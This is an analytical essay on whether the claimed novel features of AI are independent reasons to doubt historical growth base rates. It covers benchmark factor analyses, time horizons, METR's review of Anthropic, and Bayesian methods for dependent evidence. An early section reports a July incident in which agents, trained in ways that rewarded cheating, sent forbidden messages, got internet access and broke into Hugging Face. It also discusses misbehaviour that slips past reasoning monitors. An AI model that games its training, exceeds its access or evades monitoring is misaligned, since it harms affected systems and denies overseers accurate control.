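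Developers may also be able to train models to be easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra round of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and all three improved. Showing whether this can offset the trend would require a trial on a model as capable as Astra. A forecaster who expects much more capable AI should probably expect its reasoning to be harder to read than today's, but how much harder depends on what developers are willing to pay for.

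### Accidents, control and trust

Agency and opacity together can distort a forecast of accidents more than either would alone. Suppose an older model oversteps its instructions 1,000 times in a million tasks and monitors catch 95% of these, so 50 go unnoticed. A newer model oversteps half as often, but its reasoning is harder to read and monitors catch only 80%, so 100 go unnoticed. The company sees warnings fall from 950 to 400 and may conclude that the danger has more than halved, even though unnoticed cases have doubled.

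These figures are invented, but the problem affects how we should read one of OpenAI's results. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well behave better, but some of the difference could be due to undetected misbehaviour. Monitors can also look at a model's actions, which limits how much they would miss.

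The July incident supports the claim about agency more strongly than the claim about opacity, which was that engineers can't learn from a failure if they can't trace its cause. Investigators traced much of the cause of this failure, largely by reading what the agents had written. OpenAI identified several causes, including training that rewarded cheating and tasks that agents could neither solve nor safely abandon, and began changing its training in response.

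Opacity wasn't the main reason for the late response either. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand their significance. OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning weren't running on these evaluations, and the company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. So a serious accident can happen even when agents' reasoning is readable. If their reasoning were unreadable, people would probably notice a similar accident later and learn less from it.

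Agency and opacity matter to a forecast of economic growth mainly because they can lead people to distrust AI. Opacity and a record of accidents can make companies and governments slower to use AI, and slower use is a reason to keep the forecast close to the base rate.

A little evidence supports such a delay. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But it released Astra eight days after publishing that account, and a successor followed in November. A delay of weeks makes almost no difference to a forecast for 2040. A much worse accident might make more difference. American utilities ordered no new nuclear reactors for almost thirty years after 1978, although rising costs had already reduced orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

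### With and without general capability

Suppose a forecaster grants that AI will soon do most kinds of intellectual work. Much of that work takes weeks and involves many decisions, so she has already assumed that AI can work for long periods without supervision. She shouldn't count that ability again as a separate reason to distrust base rates. She still doesn't know whether the agents will keep to their tasks, and the hundredfold difference that OpenAI reports suggests that this depends heavily on how people instruct and supervise them. This uncertainty remains a separate reason to distrust the record of technologies becoming safer with use.

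In her case, the opacity claim is still almost entirely independent of capability, because knowing that a system can do a researcher's job doesn't tell her whether anyone can check its reasoning. But she should give the recent decline in readability less than full weight, since she would expect some of it from the growth in capability.

If she denies that general capability is coming, the agency claim becomes much narrower. The agents in the July incident were very good at breaking into computer systems, and she can expect more accidents of that kind without believing that AI will ever run a company. In fields where AI remains mediocre, an agent is less likely to get around the people supervising it, and the record of earlier technologies is a better guide.

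Weaker systems would still be opaque, but their opacity would matter less because people give them fewer important jobs. In a forecast of accidents, opacity is therefore more defensible than agency as a separate reason, whatever the forecaster thinks about capability. In a forecast of growth, she can leave both out, apart from a small allowance for distrust.

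## Testing whether the features rise together

If several of the features come from one ability, an AI model that does unusually well on a measure of one should also do well on measures of the others. Researchers have published well over a thousand test scores for AI models, so a forecaster can check this. She has to account for each model's release date, though, because almost every score has risen over the years, and any two things that rise over the same years will look connected.

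Suppose four models come out a year apart (the figures are invented). They score 12, 18, 28 and 42 on a coding test, and 9, 23, 27 and 41 on a translation test. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. But both sets follow the same trend, rising 10 points a year from 10 to 40. The coding scores differ from this trend by +2, −2, −2 and +2, and the translation scores by −1, +3, −3 and +1. The correlation between these differences is zero, so among these models, one that is good at coding for its year is no more likely to be good at translation for its year.

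Subtracting the trend can also hide a real connection. If a general ability raised both scores and improved steadily every year, subtracting the trend would remove most of its effect. So a correlation that remains is evidence of a common cause, but a common cause is still possible if the correlation disappears.

### How much one factor explains

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence was responsible. Researchers now apply methods descended from his to AI models. A common one finds the *first component*, the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences among models. If it captures nearly all of them, one number describes a model almost as well as its full list of scores. In people, the first component typically captures 40% to 60%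 of the differences among their scores.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried this on AI models released between 2019 and 2025. He had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks (standard tests for AI) covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variation. To allow for release dates, he then fitted a trend over time to each benchmark and analysed only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell to 77%, but all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated.

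Release dates therefore explain some of the agreement between tests, but not most of it. The rest isn't necessarily due to a general ability. A model that cost ten times as much to train as others of its year will probably beat them at everything, so the 77% may partly reflect spending.

Krakauer also found that the first component explained less of the variation among newer models. On four of the benchmarks, it explained 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised, but accepts that the newer group, with only four models, is too small to confirm the change. With four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

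Larger samples give similar shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. This related method separates what tests share from what is specific to each. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and no second factor was larger than random data would produce. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70%, but up to three factors were larger than random data would produce. Both shares are for raw scores, so they are comparable to Krakauer's 90% rather than his 77%.

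Earlier work disagreed in the same way. Krakauer cites a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models, while Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI. A set of mostly mathematics and coding questions may yield one factor because the questions test similar skills.

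Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider mix of tests, including vision and long computer tasks, and finds that the first component captures only about half the variation. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more orderly than they are. A second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks such as operating a computer but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

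This small component is directly relevant to agency because it suggests that a company can make a model better at working through long tasks without improving its mathematics equally. The evidence is weak, but it matches what Anthropic was trying to do.

Epoch AI gives two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they pay to do so because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same either way. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the industry's heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

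If the world is deep, progress on coding is a reason to expect progress on running a business. If it is contingent, the two advance together only while companies keep paying for both, and a collapse in investment would stop them both. The novelty claims are not independent in either world, but in the contingent one the premise they share is that investment will continue.

### An index that assumes one number

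The scores that Cunningham and colleagues used to measure the strength of the feedback loop come from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how it works. Old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard, so researchers can't follow progress for long on any single test. The index connects tests through the models that have taken more than one of them. Its formula is

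score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%.

On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and an α of 2, the formula predicts a score of 50% for GPT-4 and about 89% for GPT-5. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to all the real scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

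Each model has only one C because the formula allows only one, just as decathlon scoring gives every athlete a single total whether or not good sprinters tend to be good throwers. So the existence of the index is no evidence that AI has one general ability, and Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model.

Better evidence comes from how closely the formula fits. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The fit is good, but much of it comes from separating old models from new ones, which almost any measure of progress would do. The formula's errors show some specialisation among models. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves recognising places in pictures, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks in its index and also publishes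 separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. The software score might be more useful for forecasting automated AI research.

A one-point gain on the index also may not mean the same increase in ability at every level. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Whether AI is gaining points faster than before therefore depends partly on how the points are spaced.

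### Task horizons as a measure of agency

METR's *time horizon* is the closest thing to a measure of agency. METR finds out how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a set, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. The shortest tasks in the original set were steps that take a developer a few seconds, and the longest were research problems on which experts could spend eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Because the result is expressed in hours of human work, its meaning is plain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the Epoch index combines many more tests but loses this plain meaning as a result.

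Time horizons follow general scores closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which scores 1.60 on the index, and about three hours for GPT-5, which scores 2.65.

But this comparison doesn't account for release dates, and METR's models span an unusually long period. Epoch AI points out that they run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Some individual benchmarks predicted horizons poorly. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, predicted them worse than guessing the average, though few models had taken both tests. Testing for independence requires measuring how well general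 scores predict horizons among models released within a few months of each other, and I know of no published figure for that.

The horizon is also an imperfect measure of agency. A task that takes a person three hours may be hard because it has many steps or because it requires rare knowledge, and a model that has that knowledge might finish the second kind in one step. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post from within the METR project, adds that METR's tasks are well defined and easy to score, and that very long horizons are not sharply defined. The horizon doesn't measure whether a model will stay within its instructions, the part of agency that matters most for accidents.

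### Research automation

If completing long tasks and doing research were the same ability, a model's time horizon would predict how much research it can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reasons this way in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He reports that the horizon rose from about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours, so he concludes that they now fall within the horizon.

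AI models look less impressive in OpenAI's records of its own research, which the futurist Ramez Naam discusses in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would need and recorded how often its models finished them without human help. Even on tasks of under 15 minutes, the models succeeded only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that their 80% time horizon, the task length at which they would succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and says that July was about the same as the average for the whole period. Meanwhile, general scores were rising. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five more points on the index double the time horizon, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long as the figure for OpenAI's research.

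The size of this gap is better evidence than the flat trend. If horizons had doubled every four months, July's would have been about 1.7 times the level at the middle of the period, or 25 minutes instead of 15, and noise in a month of data could hide a difference that small. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the models harder work as they improved, which would hold the success rate down. Naam acknowledges that METR's tasks differ from OpenAI's. Still, a sixteenfold gap is hard to explain as noise, and it suggests that skill at well-defined tasks only partly carries over to research.

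In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and what counts as leading is a matter of judgment. According to Naam, the company's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks but completing none autonomously.

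METR followed with an outside check on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have been gaining points 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered that number very uncertain.

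This is the best evidence so far that automated research and recursive improvement go together, because METR looked for the cause of the acceleration and ruled one rival explanation out. Its weaknesses are serious all the same:

- **The measure.** The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.
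- **The models.** The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace.
- **The missing evidence.** Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces that this makes the work harder to check. He says that publishing the details would help other companies go faster.

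METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it free use of their models. The most striking number came from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this estimate little weight. The staff answered quickly, and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

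METR's findings and Naam's are more compatible than Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* suggests when it presents them as opposite sides of a debate. OpenAI's 15-minute figure concerns what models do without help, while METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant. A model that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of a day's work. OpenAI and Anthropic may also differ from each other.

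### Which pairs of features are tied

The five features make ten pairs, and the measurements cover only a few of them.

| Pair | What the measurements suggest |
|---|---|
| Agency and automation of invention | Loosely tied. Both have improved over several years, but models can work alone for much longer on tidy tasks than on real research. |
| Automation of invention and recursive improvement | Probably tied within AI research, on METR's evidence from one company. There is no comparable series for other sciences. |
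| Agency and recursive improvement | They can come apart. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up while people still directed the work. |
| Opacity and any of these three | Hardly measured. Tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning cover few models, and companies changed other things between them. |
| Copyability and any other feature | Not measurable in this way, because copyability does not vary. |

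Copyability, unlike the other features, can't be tested for correlation, because both quantities in a correlation must vary and a weak model is as easy to copy as a strong one. The cost of running each copy does vary, but it depends on a model's size and design as well as its ability, and none of these analyses includes it. The case for grouping copying with automated research therefore depends entirely on the growth model.

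The third row should change how a forecaster uses news about AI research. Progress can speed up without much autonomy, so a report that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast is only weak evidence that AI can run a project alone. A general index that contains many coding and mathematics tests would also reveal little about whether narrow capabilities were improving faster than broad ones.

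### Whether people accept the claims together

We could also ask whether forecasters who accept one novelty claim accept the rest. If they do, it might be because one premise supports all five claims, or because the forecasters read the same writers and go to the same conferences. We couldn't tell which from the correlation alone, and the same problem arises with scores that rise over the same years.

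The nearest evidence is a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together people worried about AI risk and people sceptical of it. Each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The median pair of one worried and one sceptical participant differed by 22.7 percentage points in their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

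The researchers then looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. They considered questions about AI's abilities, policy and other matters that would have an answer by 2030. Answering one of the best would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

This counts against a simple version of the shared premise. If the whole disagreement were about whether AI will have general cognitive capability within a few years, the answer to a good question about AI's abilities in 2030 ought to settle much of it. But the premise could be about what AI can do in 2060, which nothing observed by 2030 would settle. Some sceptics seem to disagree with the worried group partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some of them still see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the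 next 1,000 years.

The study also concerned catastrophe, so it doesn't show what divides people who forecast economic growth, and it didn't cover the five claims separately. To test the link directly, researchers could ask a few hundred forecasters how likely each claim is to matter by a given date, then repeat the questions under two assumptions, first that AI can do most intellectual work by then and second that it can't. If the answers still rose and fell together under each assumption, something other than that premise would have to connect them.

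## Combining reasons that depend on each other

If AI's features overlap without coinciding, a forecaster needs a way to add up the novelty claims that counts the overlap only once. Bayes' rule does this, and it is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that the record of steady growth fails as a guide to AI. She then learns something that is three times as probable if the record fails as if it holds. Her odds become 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. (These figures are invented, as are her other estimates below.)

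With several pieces of evidence, she can multiply the likelihood ratios if the pieces are conditionally independent, both when the base rate fails and when it holds. Otherwise she has to correct the product:

joint ratio = product of the separate ratios × T/F

- T is how many times as often the pieces of evidence occur together, if the hypothesis is true, as they would if they were unrelated.
- F is the same figure if the hypothesis is false.

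For conditionally independent evidence, T and F are both 1. In Stegenga and Menon's murder case, blond hair and type A blood occurred together 0.56 times as often as chance would predict among the suspects from La Jolla (T), and 2.5 times as often among the others (F). The product of the two clues' likelihood ratios is 2.25, but multiplying it by T/F reduces it to 0.5, so together the clues are evidence against the murderer being from La Jolla. Multiplying the separate ratios exaggerates the evidence for a hypothesis only if F is larger than T. F is probably larger for the novelty claims, because very capable AI could have all five features without changing the growth rate.

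### The limit set by a shared premise

Let G be the premise that AI will soon have general cognitive capability, and suppose the forecaster makes three assumptions:

- The probability of G is 0.9 if the base rate fails and 0.3 if it holds, so G itself has a likelihood ratio of 3.
- Each of the five features has a probability of 0.9 if G is true and 0.3 if it is false.
- Once she knows whether G is true, learning that AI has one of the features doesn't change her view of the other features or of the base rate.

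If the base rate fails, the probability of any one feature is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.84. If it holds, the probability is (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.48. Each feature therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.48, or 1.75, so it is a fairly weak reason. Multiplying five such ratios gives 16.4, which would raise her probability that the base rate fails from 10% to 65%.

To get the correct figure, she has to treat the features as a group. The probability of all five is 0.9⁵ = 0.590 if G is true and 0.3⁵ = 0.0024 if it is false. The joint ratio is

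(0.9 × 0.590 + 0.1 × 0.0024) / (0.3 × 0.590 + 0.7 × 0.0024) = 2.97

This takes her from 10% to only 25%. The gap between the two methods widens with each feature she adds.

| Features observed | Ratio from multiplying | Resulting probability | Correct ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 16.3% | 1.75 | 16.3% |
| 2 | 3.06 | 25.4% | 2.41 | 21.1% |
| 3 | 5.36 | 37.3% | 2.77 | 23.6% |
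| 4 | 9.38 | 51.0% | 2.92 | 24.5% |
| 5 | 16.4 | 64.6% | 2.97 | 24.8% |

The correct figures level off because all the features can do is make her more confident of G. Before seeing any of them, she gave G a 36% chance, and after seeing all five she gives it 99%. But even if she were certain of G, she would give the base rate only a 25% chance of failing, so more signs of G could not raise her estimate above 25%.

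The same holds for any numbers. If r is how many times as probable the features are with G as without it, the joint ratio in this example is (0.9r + 0.1)/(0.3r + 0.7). As r grows, this approaches 0.9/0.3 but never exceeds it. So when several features bear on a hypothesis only through a shared premise, their joint ratio can't be larger than the premise's own ratio. The joint ratio also has a lower limit of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, which it approaches as r falls towards zero. So no amount of evidence against G can lower this forecaster's probability below about 1.6%.

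*Dwindling Confirmation* (Roche and Shogenji 2014) proves a closely related result. In its example, a man called Smith reports a miracle. His report is some evidence that the miracle happened, and the miracle would be some evidence that God exists. The report supports God's existence less than it supports the miracle, because it bears on God's existence only through the miracle. Roche and Shogenji show that support weakens along such a chain on all thirteen of the main measures of support that philosophers have proposed. In the forecaster's example, the drop is very large. All five features together are 243 times as probable with G as without it, but only about three times as probable if the base rate fails as they are if it holds. A long list of features can therefore be overwhelming evidence that AI will be very capable but only weak evidence that growth will speed up.

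The proof requires the middle claim to *screen off* the evidence, meaning that once we know whether the middle claim is true, the evidence makes no further difference to the conclusion. Otherwise, evidence for the middle claim can count against the conclusion. Suppose we draw a card from a pack. Learning that it is a heart doubles the chance that it is a red jack, from 1 in 26 to 1 in 13, and learning that it is a red jack doubles the chance that it is a diamond, from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2. But a heart can't be a diamond, so the evidence directly rules out the conclusion.

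Once we account for general capability, agency adds little to a forecast of economic growth. Opacity still adds information to a forecast of accidents, so the limit doesn't apply there. A forecast of AI's own abilities should use the narrower premise that AI can do nearly all AI research.

Programs are easy to copy with or without G, so copyability has a ratio of 1 as evidence, and leaving it out lowers the joint ratio only from 2.97 to 2.92. It matters because of what would follow from G.

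Forecasters have the most room to disagree about what would follow from G. Suppose someone else thinks steady growth would be very unlikely to continue under general capability, and so puts the probability of G at 0.03 instead of 0.3 if the base rate holds. The joint ratio of the same five features is then about 26, which raises the same 10% starting probability to 75%. The two forecasters agree on the features, so adding to the list would do little to settle their dispute. They should argue about how likely steady growth would be to continue if AI could do most intellectual work. The first forecaster could also look for a reason that doesn't depend on G. One with a ratio of 2 would take her from 25% to 40%, a larger increase than any number of further signs of G could produce.

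### Claims as routes to a break

People sometimes offer the five claims as separate ways a base rate could fail, rather than as evidence that it will. Suppose each way has a 20% chance of making the base rate fail. If the five are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that the base rate fails is about 67%.

If all five routes need a premise that has a 30% probability, the total can't pass 30%, because every route fails in the other 70% of cases. Each route has a 20% chance overall, so it must have a two-thirds chance of working when the premise is true. The total is 29.9% if the routes succeed or fail independently in those cases, and 20% if they all succeed or fail together. Four extra routes therefore add at most about ten percentage points to the chance from one. Replacing one of the five with a route that also has a 20% chance but doesn't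 need the premise would raise the total to about 44%.

A forecaster might list three mechanisms by which AI could raise economic growth: a feedback loop in AI research, a slower loop in which revenue pays for more computers, and the automation of jobs by AI that keeps improving at its present pace. Any one of these might succeed where another failed. But each requires AI to do a large share of the work people do now, so the scenarios in which they succeed overlap a great deal.

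Automated invention, copying and recursive improvement are steps in a single loop, not separate routes to a break from the historical pattern. A forecaster can tell whether a claim is a step or a separate route by supposing that it is false. It is a step if the whole case for a break then fails, and a separate route if the rest of the case still holds. The difference matters because adding a route can only raise the chance of a break, while adding a step that might fail can only lower it.

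### How many reasons five reasons are worth

Often a forecaster suspects that her reasons overlap but can't say exactly which premise they share. She can then estimate their *effective number*, which is how many independent reasons would carry the same information. The standard formula comes from research on combining estimates by several experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If there are n sources and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, the number is

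n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose five neighbours estimate the height of a river, and each one's error has a variance (average squared size) of 100. A mistake they all share, such as trusting a badly placed gauge, contributes 80 of this, and individual mistakes, such as misreading the gauge, contribute 20. Averaging the five estimates reduces the individual part to 4 but leaves the shared part at 80, so the average has a variance of 84. The five estimates together are therefore only as accurate as about 1.2 independent estimates (100/84), each with a variance of 100. The formula gives the same answer, since the shared part is 80% of the variance, which makes ρ 0.8, and 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8) is about 1.2.

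By the same calculation, a thousand neighbours would count as fewer than 1.25 independent ones, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. The neuroscientists Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) derive the same formula in *Phantom Evidence* to judge displays of impressive results that all come from one AI system. Even a weak correlation sets a low limit. With a correlation of 0.1, they point out, running a thousand trials gives a researcher the equivalent of about ten independent ones, hardly more than running a hundred would.

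The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, that the sources are equally accurate, and that every pair is equally correlated. It also applies to estimates of a quantity, while reasons to distrust a base rate bear on a yes-or-no question. Joseph Kahn of Stanford addresses yes-or-no questions in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) by working with the logarithm of the odds, so that multiplying likelihood ratios becomes addition. Under similar assumptions, he gets the same factor. In his example, two experts put the chance of an event at 70% and 80%, when the chance was 50% before anyone consulted them. If their opinions are almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.95, the combined forecast is 76%. If they are independent, each supports the other, and the combined forecast is 88%, higher than either.

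If five novelty claims each had a ratio of 1.75 and a correlation of 0.8 with one another, their joint ratio would be 1.75 to the power 1.2, or about 1.95. The forecaster would then move from 10% to 18%.

Nobody has measured the correlation between the novelty claims, so 0.8 is only an example. Correlations that high are common among human experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites studies that found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five facts, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. If their errors were correlated to that degree, the thirteen together were equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. Experts tend to agree because they have similar training and look at the same data, which is also true of people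 who write about AI. But the formula uses the correlation between forecasters' errors, and two forecasters can also agree because both are right.

ρ measures whether one reason is likely to mislead when another does, once we know whether the base rate fails. The correlations between AI test scores can't serve as ρ either, because they measure whether a model that is good at one thing is good at another.

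The formula can also be wrong when its assumptions fail. In the shared-premise example, the correlation between any two features is 0.30 if the base rate holds and 0.24 if it fails, so the formula gives an effective number between 2.3 and 2.5. The exact joint ratio of 2.97 corresponds to only 1.9 features. The error grows with more features, because the formula lets the joint ratio rise well past 3, even though the shared premise makes that impossible. The effective number is therefore a reasonable rough discount when the source of the overlap is unknown, but a forecaster who can name the shared premise should do the exact calculation.

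### Reasons that strengthen each other

Dependence can also make reasons stronger together than multiplying their separate ratios would suggest. Suppose two features each have a 50% chance of being present, whether or not the base rate fails. If it fails, the features are always both present or both absent, but if it holds, they are independent. Either feature alone has a ratio of 0.5/0.5 = 1, so it is no evidence. But the chance of finding both is 0.5 if the base rate fails and 0.25 if it holds, so the pair has a ratio of 2. Finding both would raise a forecaster's probability that the base rate fails from 10% to 18%.

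Finding neither feature would also give a ratio of 2, and finding exactly one would prove that the base rate holds, so the only evidence is whether the features match. Asking specialists about one feature each can therefore miss this evidence. *A Note on Prediction Markets* (2017) describes two experts who each see one of two numbers and have to forecast how strongly such numbers are correlated. Neither learns anything about the correlation from a single number, so both repeat the initial forecast and agree immediately, though someone who saw both numbers would learn something. Similarly, a panel with one expert on copying and another on agency could miss a danger that arises only from the combination, and no formula for merging their answers would recover it.

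Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian account of the virtue of unification* (2003) shows that the support several facts together give a hypothesis is the sum of what each provides, plus an extra term for how much more informative the hypothesis makes the facts about one another. His *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2016) argues that a common origin adds support only if it also makes the facts more informative about one another. In the shared-premise example, the common source of the five features of AI is a reason to discount them, though finding it can feel like confirmation. The features occur together 7 times as often as they would by chance if the base rate holds, but only 1.3 times as often if it fails.

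Two features of AI can be stronger evidence together than separately when a break from the historical pattern would link two things that otherwise vary independently. METR's study of Anthropic is an example. Faster AI progress alone is weak evidence of a feedback loop, because the company may just have bought more computers. AI helping researchers is also weak evidence alone, because it may not speed up progress much. But if the loop is real, progress should speed up when AI contributes more to research, so seeing both rise in the same months is better evidence than their separate likelihood ratios suggest. Seeing the same pattern at several companies at different times would be better evidence still, because a shared cause such as cheaper chips would be less likely to explain it.

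Multiplying ratios also gives the wrong answer when a mechanism needs two features at once, as gunpowder needs all its ingredients, but the error is smaller. Suppose two unrelated features each have a 50% chance of being present, and a break has a 40% chance if both are present and none otherwise. The overall chance of a break is then 10%. Each feature alone has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Multiplying gives 5.1, while the correct joint ratio is 6, so the forecaster should reach 40% instead of 36%. People who defend the novelty claims by saying that only the combination is new are right that multiplying can understate the case, but in this example it does so by only four percentage points, compared with the forty-point error from shared dependence on G.

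Agreement is also stronger evidence when it comes from sources that rarely overlap. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of five programs that collected facts about Barack Obama from his Wikipedia page. Three programs that used similar methods agreed on five claims, two of which were false, including one that he had an operation on 1 May 2011. One of those three also agreed on two claims with a program that read a different part of the page, and both were true. The example is tiny and illustrative, but a forecaster can apply the same idea by giving more weight to agreement between an argument from economic theory and a set of measurements inside a laboratory than to agreement among three essays.

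### The weight on the inside view

The probability that the base rate does not apply is also the *weight on the inside view*. If w is that weight, the forecast is

w × inside-view forecast + (1 − w) × base-rate forecast

Suppose the forecaster gives the world economy a 2% chance of growing by more than 10% in some year before 2040 if the base rate applies, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If she multiplies the five ratios as though they were independent, w is 65% and her forecast is 13.6%. Allowing for the shared premise lowers w to 25% and her forecast to 6.5%, less than half as much.

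This error equals the difference between the two weights, here about 40 points, multiplied by the difference between the two forecasts. If the inside view also gave close to 2%, how she combined the reasons would hardly matter. If it gave 80%, treating the reasons as independent would add 31 points to her forecast. Dependence therefore matters most for people whose inside view departs furthest from history, who also tend to have the longest lists of reasons.

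The weight also depends on her starting figure. Hanson suggests that inside and outside views deserve roughly comparable weight, which would mean a w of about 50%. If she starts at 10%, she needs a joint ratio of 9 to get there, and no number of features can supply that through a premise with a ratio of 3. If she starts at 25%, the same five features bring her to 50%. So she needs a reason for her starting figure too. Hanson proposes counting how often events happened when someone had predicted them and said that nothing else was like them, and that count could provide one.

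Undercutting reasons can change only w, while supporting reasons can change the inside-view forecast. The same premise may affect both, so she has to be careful not to discount it twice. In the example, if the base rate doesn't apply and AI has all five features, G is almost certainly true, so she should assume G when she makes her inside-view forecast. If she lowered that forecast because she doubted G, she would be counting that doubt twice, because it had already reduced w.

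### A model that assumes independence anyway

Researchers who build models of this kind know about double counting and often accept the risk. The Digital Consciousness Model, from the research group Rethink Priorities, estimates whether AI systems have subjective experience. The version in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses 206 indicators, such as how well a system solves visual puzzles, as evidence for 20 broader features, including intelligence and whether the system has a model of itself. It weights these features differently under each of 13 theories or general views about consciousness, then averages the results. *The Economist* used an updated version in August 2026.

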